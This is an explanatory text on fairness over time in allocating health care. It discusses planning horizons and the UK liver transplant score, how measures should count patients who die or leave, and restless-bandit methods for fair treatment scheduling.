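- A finite horizon adds up results over a fixed number of periods and ignores everything afterwards.
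- A discounted infinite horizon counts every future period, but the discount factor γ gives later ones less weight.
- A long-run average divides the total by the number of periods and lets that number grow without limit. What happens in the first year, or the first century, then makes no difference.
- A target steady state is a distribution of health that the planner wants the population to reach and keep.

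Wu and colleagues used a long-run measure, which is why the largest-gain rule's early lead over sickest-first didn't count in their theorem.

### A quick gain or a larger, slower one

Suppose a clinic can treat either J or K. Treatment would raise J's health by 2 points immediately, or K's by 4 points but only after three months. Both gains would last indefinitely.

| Horizon | J's gain | K's gain | Who comes first |
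|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 | 0 | J |
| 10 months | 20 | 28 | K |
| Discounted, γ = 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.6 | J |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 20 | 29.2 | K |
| Long-run average per month | 2 | 4 | K |

With a finite horizon, J and K tie at six months. With discounting, J's total is 2 / (1 − γ) and K's is 4γ³ / (1 − γ), so K comes first if γ is above about 0.79 (γ³ > ½).

Priorities under a finite plan also change as its end approaches. Suppose the clinic makes a ten-month plan and a new pair of patients like J and K arrives every month. The slow treatment has priority in the first four months, the two treatments rank equally in the fifth, and the quick one has priority from then on, even though each new pair has the same needs. From the eighth month, the slow treatment has no value under the plan because all its benefits arrive after the plan ends.

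A short planning horizon can also leave out a death. If the clinic always treats A, B dies in the fourth month, but a three-month plan would end with both patients alive.

The clinic could avoid this by making a new ten-month plan every month, or by adding a value for the health people have when the plan ends. That value must reflect how long and how well they will live, so the clinic would still have to make a judgement about the years beyond its plan.

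### The UK's liver transplant score

Since March 2018, the UK has used a five-year horizon to help decide who gets a liver transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes a system for matching livers from dead donors to adults across the country. The system replaced regional ones and was meant to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. It covers livers from donors who die of brain injuries, about half of the total. Transplant centres choose who gets most of the others.

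The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the health service considered three goals. It could put the sickest patients first, or those who would live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain the most extra life from one. It chose the third. For most adults, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each available liver, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as

predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival on the waiting list.

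Each score is the number of days a patient is expected to live out of the next five years, so no score can exceed about 1,826, even for patients who would live longer.

Suppose L is young and would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one. M is older and would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one.

| Years counted | L's gain in years | M's gain in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
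| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 11 |

Under the five-year limit, M comes first, although L would gain more than three times as many years. A ten-year limit wouldn't change the order. L comes first only if the score counts more than 14 years, and doctors would find it much harder to predict survival that far ahead.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out another effect of the five-year limit. Most patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a transplant hardly distinguishes between them. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon patients would die without one, and a scheme meant to maximise benefit works much like a sickest-first rule. The scheme's designers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods.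 A patient group had warned them in 2015 that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

### What happened to younger patients

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, cites modelling that shows the size of the effect. The modelling used synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The younger and older groups had equally severe liver disease on the usual clinical scale.

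| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days of life without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days of life with a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough to expect a liver offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, but many younger patients had to become extremely ill first. These findings come from predicted scores, not records of who received livers, and biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions.

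Actual waiting times are consistent with this. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that people aged 26 to 39 had waited an average of 172 days before the scheme, about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. The scheme introduced the score and replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time, so the five-year limit may not explain all of the increase.

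Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, had been waiting for two years and was in pain every day. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, report that she found out about the score by accident and that her doctors could neither override it nor appeal. The investigation also quoted a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were, but the modelling does not support a claim that strong.

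Waiting for a transplant does harm that a count of days alive leaves out. One patient told PSC Support that they had waited more than three years, until age 39. By the second year they were too ill to work, and after the transplant they had to rebuild their career from nothing.

### The case for the score, and the review

Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list by giving livers to those most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

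Repeated allocation strengthens their case. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but a patient who misses one liver may get the next. If another suitable liver will arrive in two years, M should have the first and L the second, because both will then live, whereas M would die waiting for the second.

This works only if L's turn comes. If a new patient like M joins the list before each liver arrives, L keeps losing. After two years, L has one year left to live and scores as high as a new M, but only because L is now just as close to death. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that this kind of decline makes a transplant less likely to succeed and that some young patients die before they get one. Time spent waiting doesn't raise the score, so it can't correct the problem.

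The evidence that the scheme saves lives is strongest for its early years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, with no harm to survival after transplants. The evidence in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly.

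NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in 2022, after finding that it gave too few livers to cancer patients, but kept the five-year limit. In 2025 it reviewed the whole scheme. The patient organisations asked it to give more weight to years of life beyond the limit and to include quality of life. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, says the review's draft report recommended a score based on need, with quality of life among the measures. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted factor, and patients would be able to appeal.

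A score based on need would remove the five-year forecast of benefit, but it wouldn't count the 37 years a transplant would give L. The draft would help younger patients by counting more of their current suffering, not by using a longer horizon.

At the turn of 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director for transplantation announced that the review was complete and that work to implement it would follow (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). That may take time, since PSC Support complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not happened after more than five years.

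### How many rounds a fair total takes

A horizon can also be too short for any plan to be fair. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* gives an example in which one of two people receives a resource in each round. The first person gains 2 each time they receive it, and the second gains 1. No single round can be fair, but if the first person receives the resource once and the second receives it twice, both have gained 2 after three rounds.

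If everyone's gain τᵢ is a whole number and there is one treatment per round, the smallest number of rounds that gives everyone the same total is

*T* = *L*/τ₁ + *L*/τ₂ + … + *L*/τₙ,

where *L* is the least common multiple of the gains. This assumes that the planner may give turns to people who gain less. Here *L* is 2, so *T* = 1 + 2 = 3.

The result is very sensitive to small changes. If the first person gained 2.1 instead of 2, exact equality would take 31 rounds, 10 for the first person and 21 for the second. But after three rounds their totals would already be 2.1 and 2, which few people would call unfair.

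In another of the paper's examples, each person also benefits somewhat when the other receives the resource, much as an ambulance stationed in one district can serve the next. Perfect equality takes 1,109 rounds, but a small difference can be reached in far fewer. The best plan for five rounds leaves a difference of about 13%, and 15 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.1%.

Choosing the fairest option in each round doesn't always lead to a fair total. The paper proves this with three people, and the following numbers fit its example. Giving the resource to the first person adds 0.1 to their total and nothing to anyone else's. Giving it to the second or third adds 1 to that person's total and 0.5 to the first person's. If the second and third people each get one turn, all three have 1 after two rounds. But for a planner who looks only at the present round, choosing the first person creates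 a gap of 0.1 and choosing either of the others creates a gap of 1. The planner therefore chooses the first person every time, and the other two never get anything.

The paper applies the method to ambulances in Utrecht, a Dutch city that it divides into 217 zones. There are 19 ambulances and 18 bases. A zone counts as covered if enough ambulances can reach it within 15 minutes, and denser zones need more ambulances, up to four. At least 95% of zones must be covered every day, and only a limited number of ambulances can change base overnight. Over 30 days, the planner tries to minimise the difference in coverage between the zones covered most often and least often.

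This model assumes that days of cover add up, which is reasonable for a zone, where one day without cover doesn't change the next day's need. The assumption fits patients less well. Someone who has a heart attack on an uncovered day gets no benefit from extra cover next week, and a patient who deteriorates while waiting may gain less from a later treatment. Each delay can then change the number of rounds needed for equality, or make equality impossible.

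### Choosing a fair steady state

A health service can choose the long-run result it wants and work backwards, instead of planning for a fixed number of rounds. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for an unchanging allocation rule that leads a population to a fair steady state.

A distribution μ is steady if μ = μ*P*, where *P* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the chosen rule. People still move, but the share in each state stays the same. By a standard theorem, a population will reach the same steady distribution from any starting point if people can eventually get from every state to every other and don't move in a fixed cycle. Rateike and colleagues search the rules that meet these conditions and a fairness requirement for the one with the best long-run result. In their main example, a bank maximises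 its long-run profit while making the distribution of credit scores the same in two groups.

A health version might have two towns, Hillside and Riverside, with 100 people each. Each month, 10% of healthy people in Hillside fall ill and 20% in Riverside. Half of the ill people who get treatment recover, and nobody recovers without it. The healthy share in each town settles at *r* / (*r* + *s*), where *r* is the monthly chance that an ill person recovers and *s* is the monthly chance that a healthy person falls ill. The qualified share in Zhang and colleagues' model follows the same formula. For the healthy share to settle at 60% in both towns, the service must treat 30% of ill people in Hillside and 60% in Riverside each month.

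| | Healthy in Hillside | Healthy in Riverside | Treatments needed next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 30% | 45 |
| After 1 month | 82.5% | 45% | 38 |
| After 2 months | 77% | 52.5% | 35 |
| Long run | 60% | 60% | 36 |

The towns end up equal, but Hillside's healthy share falls by a third. Some of that fall was unavoidable, since treating every ill person there would still have left only 83% healthy. The rest comes from making the towns equal, and it harms people in Hillside from the first month.

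The rule also needs 45 treatments in the first month, although 36 a month are enough in the long run. A service with a fixed supply of 36 a month could sustain the fair state but couldn't follow the rule from the start. It would need a different rule for the early months, whereas Rateike and colleagues prefer a constant rule because it is predictable. Their method lets planners see how each group fares before the fair state is reached, but planners have to decide how much hardship is acceptable.

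The method requires good estimates of the probabilities that people move between states, and those probabilities must stay the same until the population settles. A new drug or an epidemic would change them. Death violates the theorem's first condition, because nobody leaves that state. If a model includes death but no newcomers, and everyone can eventually die, its only steady state has everyone dead.

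### The dispute over discounting future health

NICE's discount rate of 3.5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.966, so a QALY gained in 30 years counts as 0.36 of a QALY gained today. This puts prevention at a disadvantage, because its costs come now and its benefits much later. Suppose one programme adds 1 QALY per patient this year and another, at the same price, prevents an illness and adds 2 QALYs per patient in 30 years. The prevention programme's benefit is worth 0.71 QALYs at 3.5%, less than the first programme's 1 QALY, but 1.28 QALYs at a rate of 1.5%.

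Discounting also reduces the advantage of the young. If a treatment would save the life of either a 20-year-old with 60 healthy years left or a 60-year-old with 20, the results are:

| Annual rate | 20-year-old | 60-year-old | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 1.5% | 40.0 | 17.4 | 2.3 |
| 3.5% | 25.8 | 14.7 | 1.8 |

The younger patient still comes first at every discount rate. A five-year limit is much harsher because it counts the first five years in full and ignores the rest, so both patients would score 5.

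The main economic argument for discounting health is that money can grow. Suppose £10,000 buys 1 QALY today. If the health service invests the money at 3.5% instead, it will have £10,350 next year, enough for 1.035 QALYs at the same price. If next year's health counts as much as this year's, the service should wait, and next year it should wait again for the same reason. Discounting health at the same rate as money removes the reason for delay.

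This argument depends on the price of health staying the same. If a QALY becomes 3.5% more expensive each year, waiting buys no extra health, even if future health isn't discounted. Many health services also can't invest their budgets, and where they can, patients such as A and B lose health while the money grows. The argument shows that planners need to treat money and health consistently, but not that a year of health is worth less because it comes later.

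Supporters of discounting also point to uncertainty about the future, since patients may die of something else or a better treatment may make today's unnecessary. But a forecast of QALYs should already allow for the chance of death, so discounting for it again would count that risk twice. Others argue that people prefer to have good things sooner. That preference may justify discounting within one person's life, if the person agrees, but it is a weaker reason to discount one person's health for another's benefit.

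Suppose two people would have identical lives, and a treatment would give each of them an extra QALY at 50. One is 50 now and the other is 20. A health service that discounts at 3.5% a year would rather treat one 50-year-old than spend the same amount now to secure the gain at 50 for two 20-year-olds. On the whole-life view, the older and younger person have equal claims because they differ only in when they were born. Someone could still favour the older person because medicine may improve in the next 30 years and help the younger one anyway. That is a reason to forecast how much better off the younger person will be, which will differ between illnesses, rather than apply the same discount rate to every illness.

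## Who is counted when patients die or leave

When the clinic treats A every month, B's health falls to 1 by the third month and to 0 in the fourth, when B dies. Just before B's death, the Gini index of health is 0.41. A is then the only living patient, so the index among the living drops to 0, the score for perfect equality. If the clinic keeps B in the calculation with a health of 0, the index rises to 0.5.

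A fairness measure can treat the dead in three ways:

- It can drop them and compare only the living.
- It can keep them, with a health of zero from the time they die.
- It can compare completed lifetimes, adding up all the health each person has from birth to death.

Suppose five patients have health of 9, 8, 7, 5 and 1, and the sickest may die this month while the others' health stays the same. Over their whole lives, the first four will have 75, 70, 65 and 60 QALYs. The sickest will have 50 if they survive and recover, and 30 if they die now. Each table cell gives the score if the sickest patient survives the month, then the score if they die.

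| Treatment of the dead | Average | Lowest | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6 → 7.25 | 1 → 5 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| Keep them at zero | 6 → 5.8 | 1 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
| Completed lifetimes, in QALYs | 64 → 60 | 50 → 30 | 0.08 → 0.13 |

If the clinic stops counting patients who die, all three scores improve even though nobody's health has improved. The other two methods count each death as a loss, but they have problems of their own.

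Once a patient has died and their score stays at zero, the lowest score and the product of the scores also stay at zero, whatever the clinic does for the other four. A clinic that maximised either would have no further reason to treat anyone. It could maximise the sum instead, or compare the next-lowest patient whenever the lowest are tied. After a century all five patients have died, so the average score is zero and the Gini index is undefined.

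Comparing completed lifetimes avoids both problems, but the clinic has to forecast how long living patients will survive or wait decades until they have died. Under this method, a death can also reduce measured inequality. If the sickest patient were 90 and had already had 80 QALYs, more than the others will ever have, keeping that patient alive would widen the gap in lifetime QALYs.

### The mortality paradox

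Economists have the same difficulty measuring poverty. The simplest measure is the share of living people whose income is below a poverty line. If two people in five are poor and one of them dies, measured poverty falls from 40% to 25%. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, pointed out that all the common measures behave this way and called the problem the mortality paradox. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, stated the general point that measured poverty is lower when poor people's chances of survival are worse.

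Kanbur and Mukherjee propose continuing to count people who die early until they would have reached a normal lifespan, such as 80. Suppose rich people live to 80, but poor people die at 40 and someone equally poor takes their place. If there is one living poor person for every rich one, the measured poverty rate is 50%. But for each living poor person there is another who has died and would still be under 80, so the corrected rate is two-thirds.

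Each dead person must also be assigned an imaginary income, which Kanbur and Mukherjee base on what the person used to earn. If it equals the person's earlier income, the measure is neutral about death, and if it is lower, an early death adds to poverty. In one of their examples, the normal lifespan is 100, the dead are assigned an income of zero, and poor people live exactly at the poverty line, so only the lost years count. In one population, 20% are poor and die at 50, which gives a score of 20% × 0.5 = 10%. In another, 15% are poor and die at 30, which gives 15% × 0.7 = 10.5%, a worse score even though a smaller share of its people are poor. The order would reverse if the normal lifespan were set above 110.

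Lefebvre and colleagues argue for assigning everyone who dies early, rich or poor, the same imaginary income, the level at which a person would be indifferent between living on it and being dead. If this income is below the poverty line, everyone who dies early counts as poor. An income above the line would mean that life in poverty is worse than death, and none of them would count as poor.

They tested the corrections on Belgians aged 60 or over, 20.8% of whom were poor in 2006. Adding the missing people at their earlier incomes raised poverty rates by about one percentage point. Giving them the indifference income instead raised the rates by six or seven points. Most of the larger correction therefore comes from treating early death as a kind of poverty. Anyone who defines poverty as a lack of money should accept only the smaller correction.

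This objection is weaker for health, since death is plainly a loss of health. The QALY scale also has a built-in indifference point, because zero means as bad as death. Counting the dead at zero applies Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal to health.

A health service could instead report the health of living people alongside life expectancy. Lefebvre and colleagues object that a famine lowers life expectancy only while it lasts. In later years, both figures are based on survivors who were better off before it. A list of everyone who was alive before the famine would still show the loss.

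### Scottish men, 1999 to 2004

How a study counts people who die can reverse its findings. In *Accounting for the dead in the longitudinal analysis of income-related health inequalities*, Petrie, Allanson and Gerdtham (2010) used a British household survey to examine whether changes in health over five years had favoured richer or poorer people, relative to their initial health. About 5% of the Scottish men died during that time.

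The researchers first left out the dead and gave extra weight to survivors who had resembled them in 1999. With this method, the changes among Scottish men favoured the poor, though not significantly. When the researchers counted the dead at zero, the changes significantly favoured the rich. For Scottish women, and for men and women in England and Wales, both methods favoured the rich, but counting the dead made the effect 5 to 15 times as large.

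Reweighting, a standard remedy when people leave a survey, fails for deaths. A survivor can't stand in for someone who was equally ill in 1999 and died, because the survivor's health by definition held up better. The finding also doesn't depend on scoring death at exactly zero. When death is scored at 0.319, the lowest score of any survivor, the result for Scottish men still favours the rich.

Age may explain part of the pattern. In 1999, the Scottish men who later died were 71 on average, while those who completed the 2004 interview were 44. If older people had lower incomes, poorer people would die at higher rates even if income had no effect on survival. Comparing people of the same age, or comparing completed lifetimes, would help separate the effects of age and income.

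### Outcomes that death leaves undefined

Medical researchers distinguish missing results from undefined ones. A quality-of-life result is missing if a living patient skips the questionnaire, because the patient has a quality of life that nobody recorded, and undefined if the patient has died, because there is none to record.

Suppose a trial treats 100 patients and leaves 100 similar patients untreated. In each group, 60 robust patients survive either way and score 70 out of 100 for quality of life. Another 20 are frail and survive only if treated, with a score of 30. The remaining 20 die either way. Survivors average 60 with treatment and 70 without it, so the treatment looks harmful even though it saved 20 lives and hurt nobody. A clinic that switches to a sickest-first rule could get the same misleading result if it keeps more frail patients alive.

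*Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) applied four ways of handling deaths to a radiotherapy trial of 686 patients whose cancer was pressing on the spinal canal. The trial compared a single dose with several doses, and 39% of the patients had died by the eighth week. The last column shows how much higher or lower quality of life was with a single dose than with several, on a scale of 0 to 100.

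| Approach | Question | Invented trial | Radiotherapy trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | What if nobody had died? | Depends on guesses about the dead | −4.04 |
| Composite | What if death scores 0? | +6 | −3.25 |
| While alive | What was each patient's last score? | Depends on scores before death | −3.70 |
| Always survivors | What about patients who would live either way? | 0 | −3.78 |

None of the differences in the radiotherapy trial was statistically significant. The four answers are close together partly because a similar share of each group died, 40% of patients given one dose and 38% of those given several. In the invented trial, treatment affects survival, so the answers are further apart.

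*The estimands framework*, a guide to defining what a trial measures, rejects the hypothetical question for a prostate cancer trial because nobody can prevent every death and the question has no clear meaning. The composite approach needs a score for death, which few questionnaires provide, according to *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes*. The while-alive approach can make a treatment look better than it is if the treatment kills patients before their health declines. Researchers can't identify the always survivors, because each patient gets only one of the treatments, and an analysis limited to that group leaves out the 20 patients whom treatment saved.

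A simpler option is to report two numbers. *Handling missing values in patient-reported outcome data* reports the average quality of life among living cancer patients at each stage, along with the probability of surviving that long. In the invented trial, readers would see an average of 60 with 80% alive in one group, and an average of 70 with 60% alive in the other. They would have to weigh the two numbers themselves, but they wouldn't mistake a lower average for harm when it came from keeping more patients alive.

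### Patients who leave alive

People also leave because a service treats them badly, much as women in the Eutopia simulation applied for fewer loans as they fell behind. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how this can shrink a minority. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers,

and the share who stay falls as the service makes more errors. If 100 people join each month and 90% of users stay, the group settles at 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000. If only 80% stay, it settles at 500.

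In one simulation, two groups start at the same size, and a program classifies both about equally well. By chance, slightly fewer people from one group remain. The developers retrain the program on whoever is left, so it fits the larger group a little better, and more people from the smaller group leave. After 500 rounds, the data contain almost nobody from the smaller group.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the program mainly on the cases it handles worst, which can be done without knowing who belongs to which group. In their simulation, this kept both groups from leaving. They also tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. Among online workers who typed tweets in African-American English, the share willing to keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. But the researchers only asked people about their intentions and simulated the later rounds,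 so they didn't observe anyone leaving. They consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the worst-served cases may not belong to groups that have suffered discrimination, and the same warning applies to medical treatment.

A fairness rule may not prevent such losses. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) showed in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that a group can keep shrinking if the rule equalises something other than what makes people stay. They suggest that patients might stay with a diagnostic service if it diagnoses them correctly. If so, a service that gave two groups equal rates of positive diagnoses could still drive away the group it misdiagnosed more often. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) reports a similar result for platforms that match users with each other, where a method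 designed to retain users did so better than one designed to treat them fairly.

Patients also leave because they have recovered or are too ill to travel, so a high dropout rate doesn't prove that a clinic's care is bad. Petrie and colleagues' survey was not a treatment programme, but it gives some idea of who drops out. About 30% of the Scottish men did not complete the later interview for reasons other than death, six times as many as died. Across the whole sample, people who dropped out for reasons other than death were more likely to have been poor and ill at the start.

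Suppose a programme enrols 100 patients from each of two villages. At the end, 90 patients remain from the first village, of whom 60 are well, and 60 remain from the second, of whom 40 are well. The success rate among those who remain is two-thirds in both villages. But the rate among everyone who enrolled could be anywhere from 60% to 70% in the first village and from 40% to 80% in the second, depending on what happened to the patients who left. The programme could narrow these ranges by tracing a random sample of those who left.

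### Newcomers and lost time

People who join a population also affect its measured inequality. Allanson and Petrie (2013), in *Accounting for Population Change in the Longitudinal Analysis of Income-Related Health Inequalities*, found that health inequality between richer and poorer adults in Great Britain rose between 1999 and 2004. Deaths and young people reaching adulthood in those years made the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been. A planner who compared only overall inequality in the two years would have underestimated how much it grew among people present throughout.

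If fairness depends on past treatment, newcomers also need a starting record. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest filling a migrant's absent years with an income at the poverty line, so that those years neither add to poverty nor reduce it. For a clinic that counts treatments, the nearest equivalent is to start newcomers at the current patients' average. In the earlier example, where the clinic's only patient had received ten treatments, the newcomer would also start at ten, and the two would take turns instead of the newcomer getting the next ten.

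Whether newcomers deserve that compensation depends on why they were absent. Someone who was healthy or treated elsewhere lost nothing. Someone the service wrongly turned away has a claim against it, like the kidney patients whose waiting time OPTN restored. The hardest case is someone who was ill for years in a place with no clinic. On the whole-life view, that person's past illness counts no matter who was responsible for it. If the clinic only has to be fair in its own decisions, it owes the newcomer nothing for those years, but the newcomer may still come first because of present need.

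Returning patients should keep their old records. Otherwise, anyone who had received more than the average could leave, register again and gain priority.

### Matching the count to the purpose

| Purpose | People who die | People who leave alive |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to treat next | Count predicted deaths as a loss of all future health | Keep their records in case they return |
| Judge past decisions | Keep everyone who was eligible at the start, at zero after death until a set date | Trace them, or report the best and worst cases |
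| Plan care for current patients | Drop them, but report how many died | Drop those who no longer need care and look for the rest |
| Compare whole lives | Use completed lifetimes | Include their health after they left |

The count should be strictest when judging past decisions, because a service's result shouldn't improve when patients it failed die or leave. Fixing the list of patients at the start prevents this. It would also have revealed the failure at the clinic in the earlier example, which passed its monthly test while patients in South became too frail to qualify. The set date also matters. If it is five years away, someone who dies at 40 and someone who dies at 90 both score zero from their death until that date, so a service with many old patients will look worse than one with few. Kanbur and Mukherjee's normal lifespan deals with this by removing people from the count at the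 age when most would have died anyway.

Hospices are an exception. Nearly all their patients die whatever care they receive, so counting patients as zero after death would hide the difference between good and bad care. The while-alive measure suits hospices better because their purpose is to relieve pain in the time patients have left. But a hospice should still report how long its patients live, in case it is shortening their lives.

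## Computing fair plans for many patients

Once a health service has decided whom to count and what to equalise, it still has to find a plan. This is easy for A and B, because there are only 121 possible combinations of their health levels and the clinic has two choices a month. With ten patients on the same scale, there are about 26 billion combinations.

Researchers model such problems as restless bandits, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler can play only a few machines at a time, and the machines are restless because they keep changing whether or not anyone plays them. In the medical version, each machine is a patient with their own Markov decision process and two actions, treat or wait. The patients affect each other only through the limit on treatments per period.

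That limit makes exact planning impractical. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that the problem is "PSPACE-hard" even if the planner knows every transition probability. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and no known method is always fast.

### Putting a price on treatment

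In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed replacing the limit on treatments with a penalty. Suppose the clinic can treat as many patients as it likes, but each treatment counts as a loss of a fixed number of months of health. Treating one patient no longer prevents the clinic from treating another, so it can work out the best plan for each patient separately. A patient's Whittle index is the penalty at which treating them now and waiting are equally good. The clinic calculates every patient's index and treats those with the highest ones, up to the original limit.

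Hillside and Riverside, the two towns from the discussion of steady states, provide a two-state example. Each month, a healthy person has a 10% chance of falling ill in Hillside and a 20% chance in Riverside. Sick people recover only if treated, and treatment has a 50% chance of curing them. A healthy person's index is 0 because treating them achieves nothing.

For an ill person, let *r*₁ be the monthly chance of recovery with treatment, *r*₀ the chance without it, and *s* the chance that a healthy person falls ill. Let *D* be the number of extra healthy months that someone who is healthy now can expect compared with someone who is ill, if neither gets treatment. The healthy person is one month ahead already, and the lead carries over to the next month with probability 1 − *s* − *r*₀. So

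*D* = 1 + (1 − *s* − *r*₀) *D*, which gives *D* = 1 / (*s* + *r*₀).

Treatment raises the chance of being healthy next month by *r*₁ − *r*₀, so

index = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*s* + *r*₀).

In Hillside the index is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A recovered patient stays healthy for ten months on average, and treatment works half the time, so a treatment is worth up to five months of health. In Riverside the index is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If 30% of ill people in Hillside recovered without treatment, the index there would fall to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because many treatments would go to people who didn't need them.

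The largest-gain rule would rank ill people in the two towns equally, since treatment raises anyone's chance of being healthy next month by half. The index also accounts for how long the recovery will last, which can matter a great deal. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) reports simulations in which a rule based only on the next period did worse than choosing patients at random.

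The method requires that, as the charge rises, waiting becomes the best choice in more health states and stays best wherever it already was. Under further technical conditions, ranking patients by index comes close to the best possible plan when there are many patients. But the index is much harder to use when health has several levels and staff see only symptoms. Meshram and Kaza (2025), in *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, conclude that it would then need strong extra assumptions. They instead use the charge in approximate methods.

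### Patients who never reach the top of the list

Suppose the two towns, with 100 people each, share 16 treatments a month. Ranking by index puts every ill person in Hillside ahead of every ill person in Riverside. Within four months Hillside needs all 16 treatments, and from then on Riverside gets none.

| Treatments a month | Rule | Healthy in Hillside, long run | Healthy in Riverside, long run |
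|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Rank by index | 80% | 0% |
| 16 | Equal health | 27% | 27% |
| 36 | Rank by index | 83% | 48% |
| 36 | Equal health | 60% | 60% |

Requiring equal health reduces the number of healthy people by a larger share when treatment is scarcer. With 16 treatments, 53 people are healthy instead of 80, a reduction of about a third. With 36 treatments, the reduction is about a tenth.

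Li and Varakantham found the same pattern in a simulation of 100 people with 10 treatments per period. Over 1,000 periods there were enough treatments for each person to receive 100, but the index rule left almost half of the people untreated throughout and treated 30% of all the people more than 50 times. They argue that this neglect can sustain itself, because people who go without treatment may decline to a state where it does little for them, which lowers their index further.

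### Guaranteeing everyone a chance

In *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare*, Chen and Marrero (2024) reviewed 103 articles and found two main ways to build fairness into these methods. A planner can make fairness a constraint that every plan must satisfy, or include it in the score that the plan maximises.

Minimum guarantees are constraints. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) keeps each person's probability of treatment in every period between a lower and an upper limit. Li and Varakantham instead guarantee each person a minimum number of treatments in any stretch of a given length. Their method ranks people by index until someone's guarantee is about to be broken, then gives that person the place of the lowest-ranked patient due for treatment. They prove that waiting until the last moment is the best way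 to meet the guarantee, under certain conditions on how quickly people improve and decline.

A minimum probability gives any one person weaker protection. If the service with 16 treatments set aside four a month for Riverside, about 90 people there would be ill at any time, each with a 4% chance of treatment that month. More than half of those ill at the start of a year would still be waiting at the end. Guaranteeing each person a number of treatments per year prevents this if the budget is large enough. If there are *k* treatments per period and each of *N* people is promised *m* treatments in every *L* periods, *N m* can't exceed *k L*.

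Li and Varakantham tested guaranteeing each person two treatments in every 15, 30 or 50 periods. With the two longer windows, their method produced more benefit than the simpler rules they compared it with. With the 15-period window, the benefit fell sharply. But guaranteeing 100 people two treatments each would take 200 treatments every 15 periods, and the simulated service had only 150. The result therefore doesn't show how much benefit would be lost under a strict guarantee that the service had enough treatments to meet.

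Neither kind of guarantee makes people equally healthy. If four treatments a month were reserved for Riverside, 10% of its people would be healthy, compared with 60% in Hillside. Guarantees can also waste treatments. Killian and colleagues give the example of a diabetes programme that lends out blood-sugar monitors. One group of patients improves quickly with a monitor, another improves slowly, and a third dislikes the technology but improves without it. If all three are guaranteed the same minimum, the third group gets monitors that the second could have used.

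Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, try to avoid this by giving people chances of treatment in proportion to their benefit, defined as the share of time a person would be healthy if always treated minus the share if never treated. This benefit is 0.83 in Hillside and 0.71 in Riverside, so someone in Hillside would get about 17% more treatments than someone in Riverside. That split is far more even than the one from ranking by index. However, the chances depend on long-run benefit, not on whether a person is ill this month, so many treatments in this example would go to healthy people.

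### Aiming for equal outcomes

Killian and colleagues put fairness into the score. They divide people into groups, such as age bands, and decide how many treatments each group gets. Within each group, they still treat the people with the highest indices. They compare two ways of dividing the treatments:

- The maximin method gives the first treatment to the group with the lowest average outcome, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the treatments run out.
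- The Nash method gives each treatment to the group whose outcome it would raise by the largest proportion. This maximises the product of the groups' outcomes.

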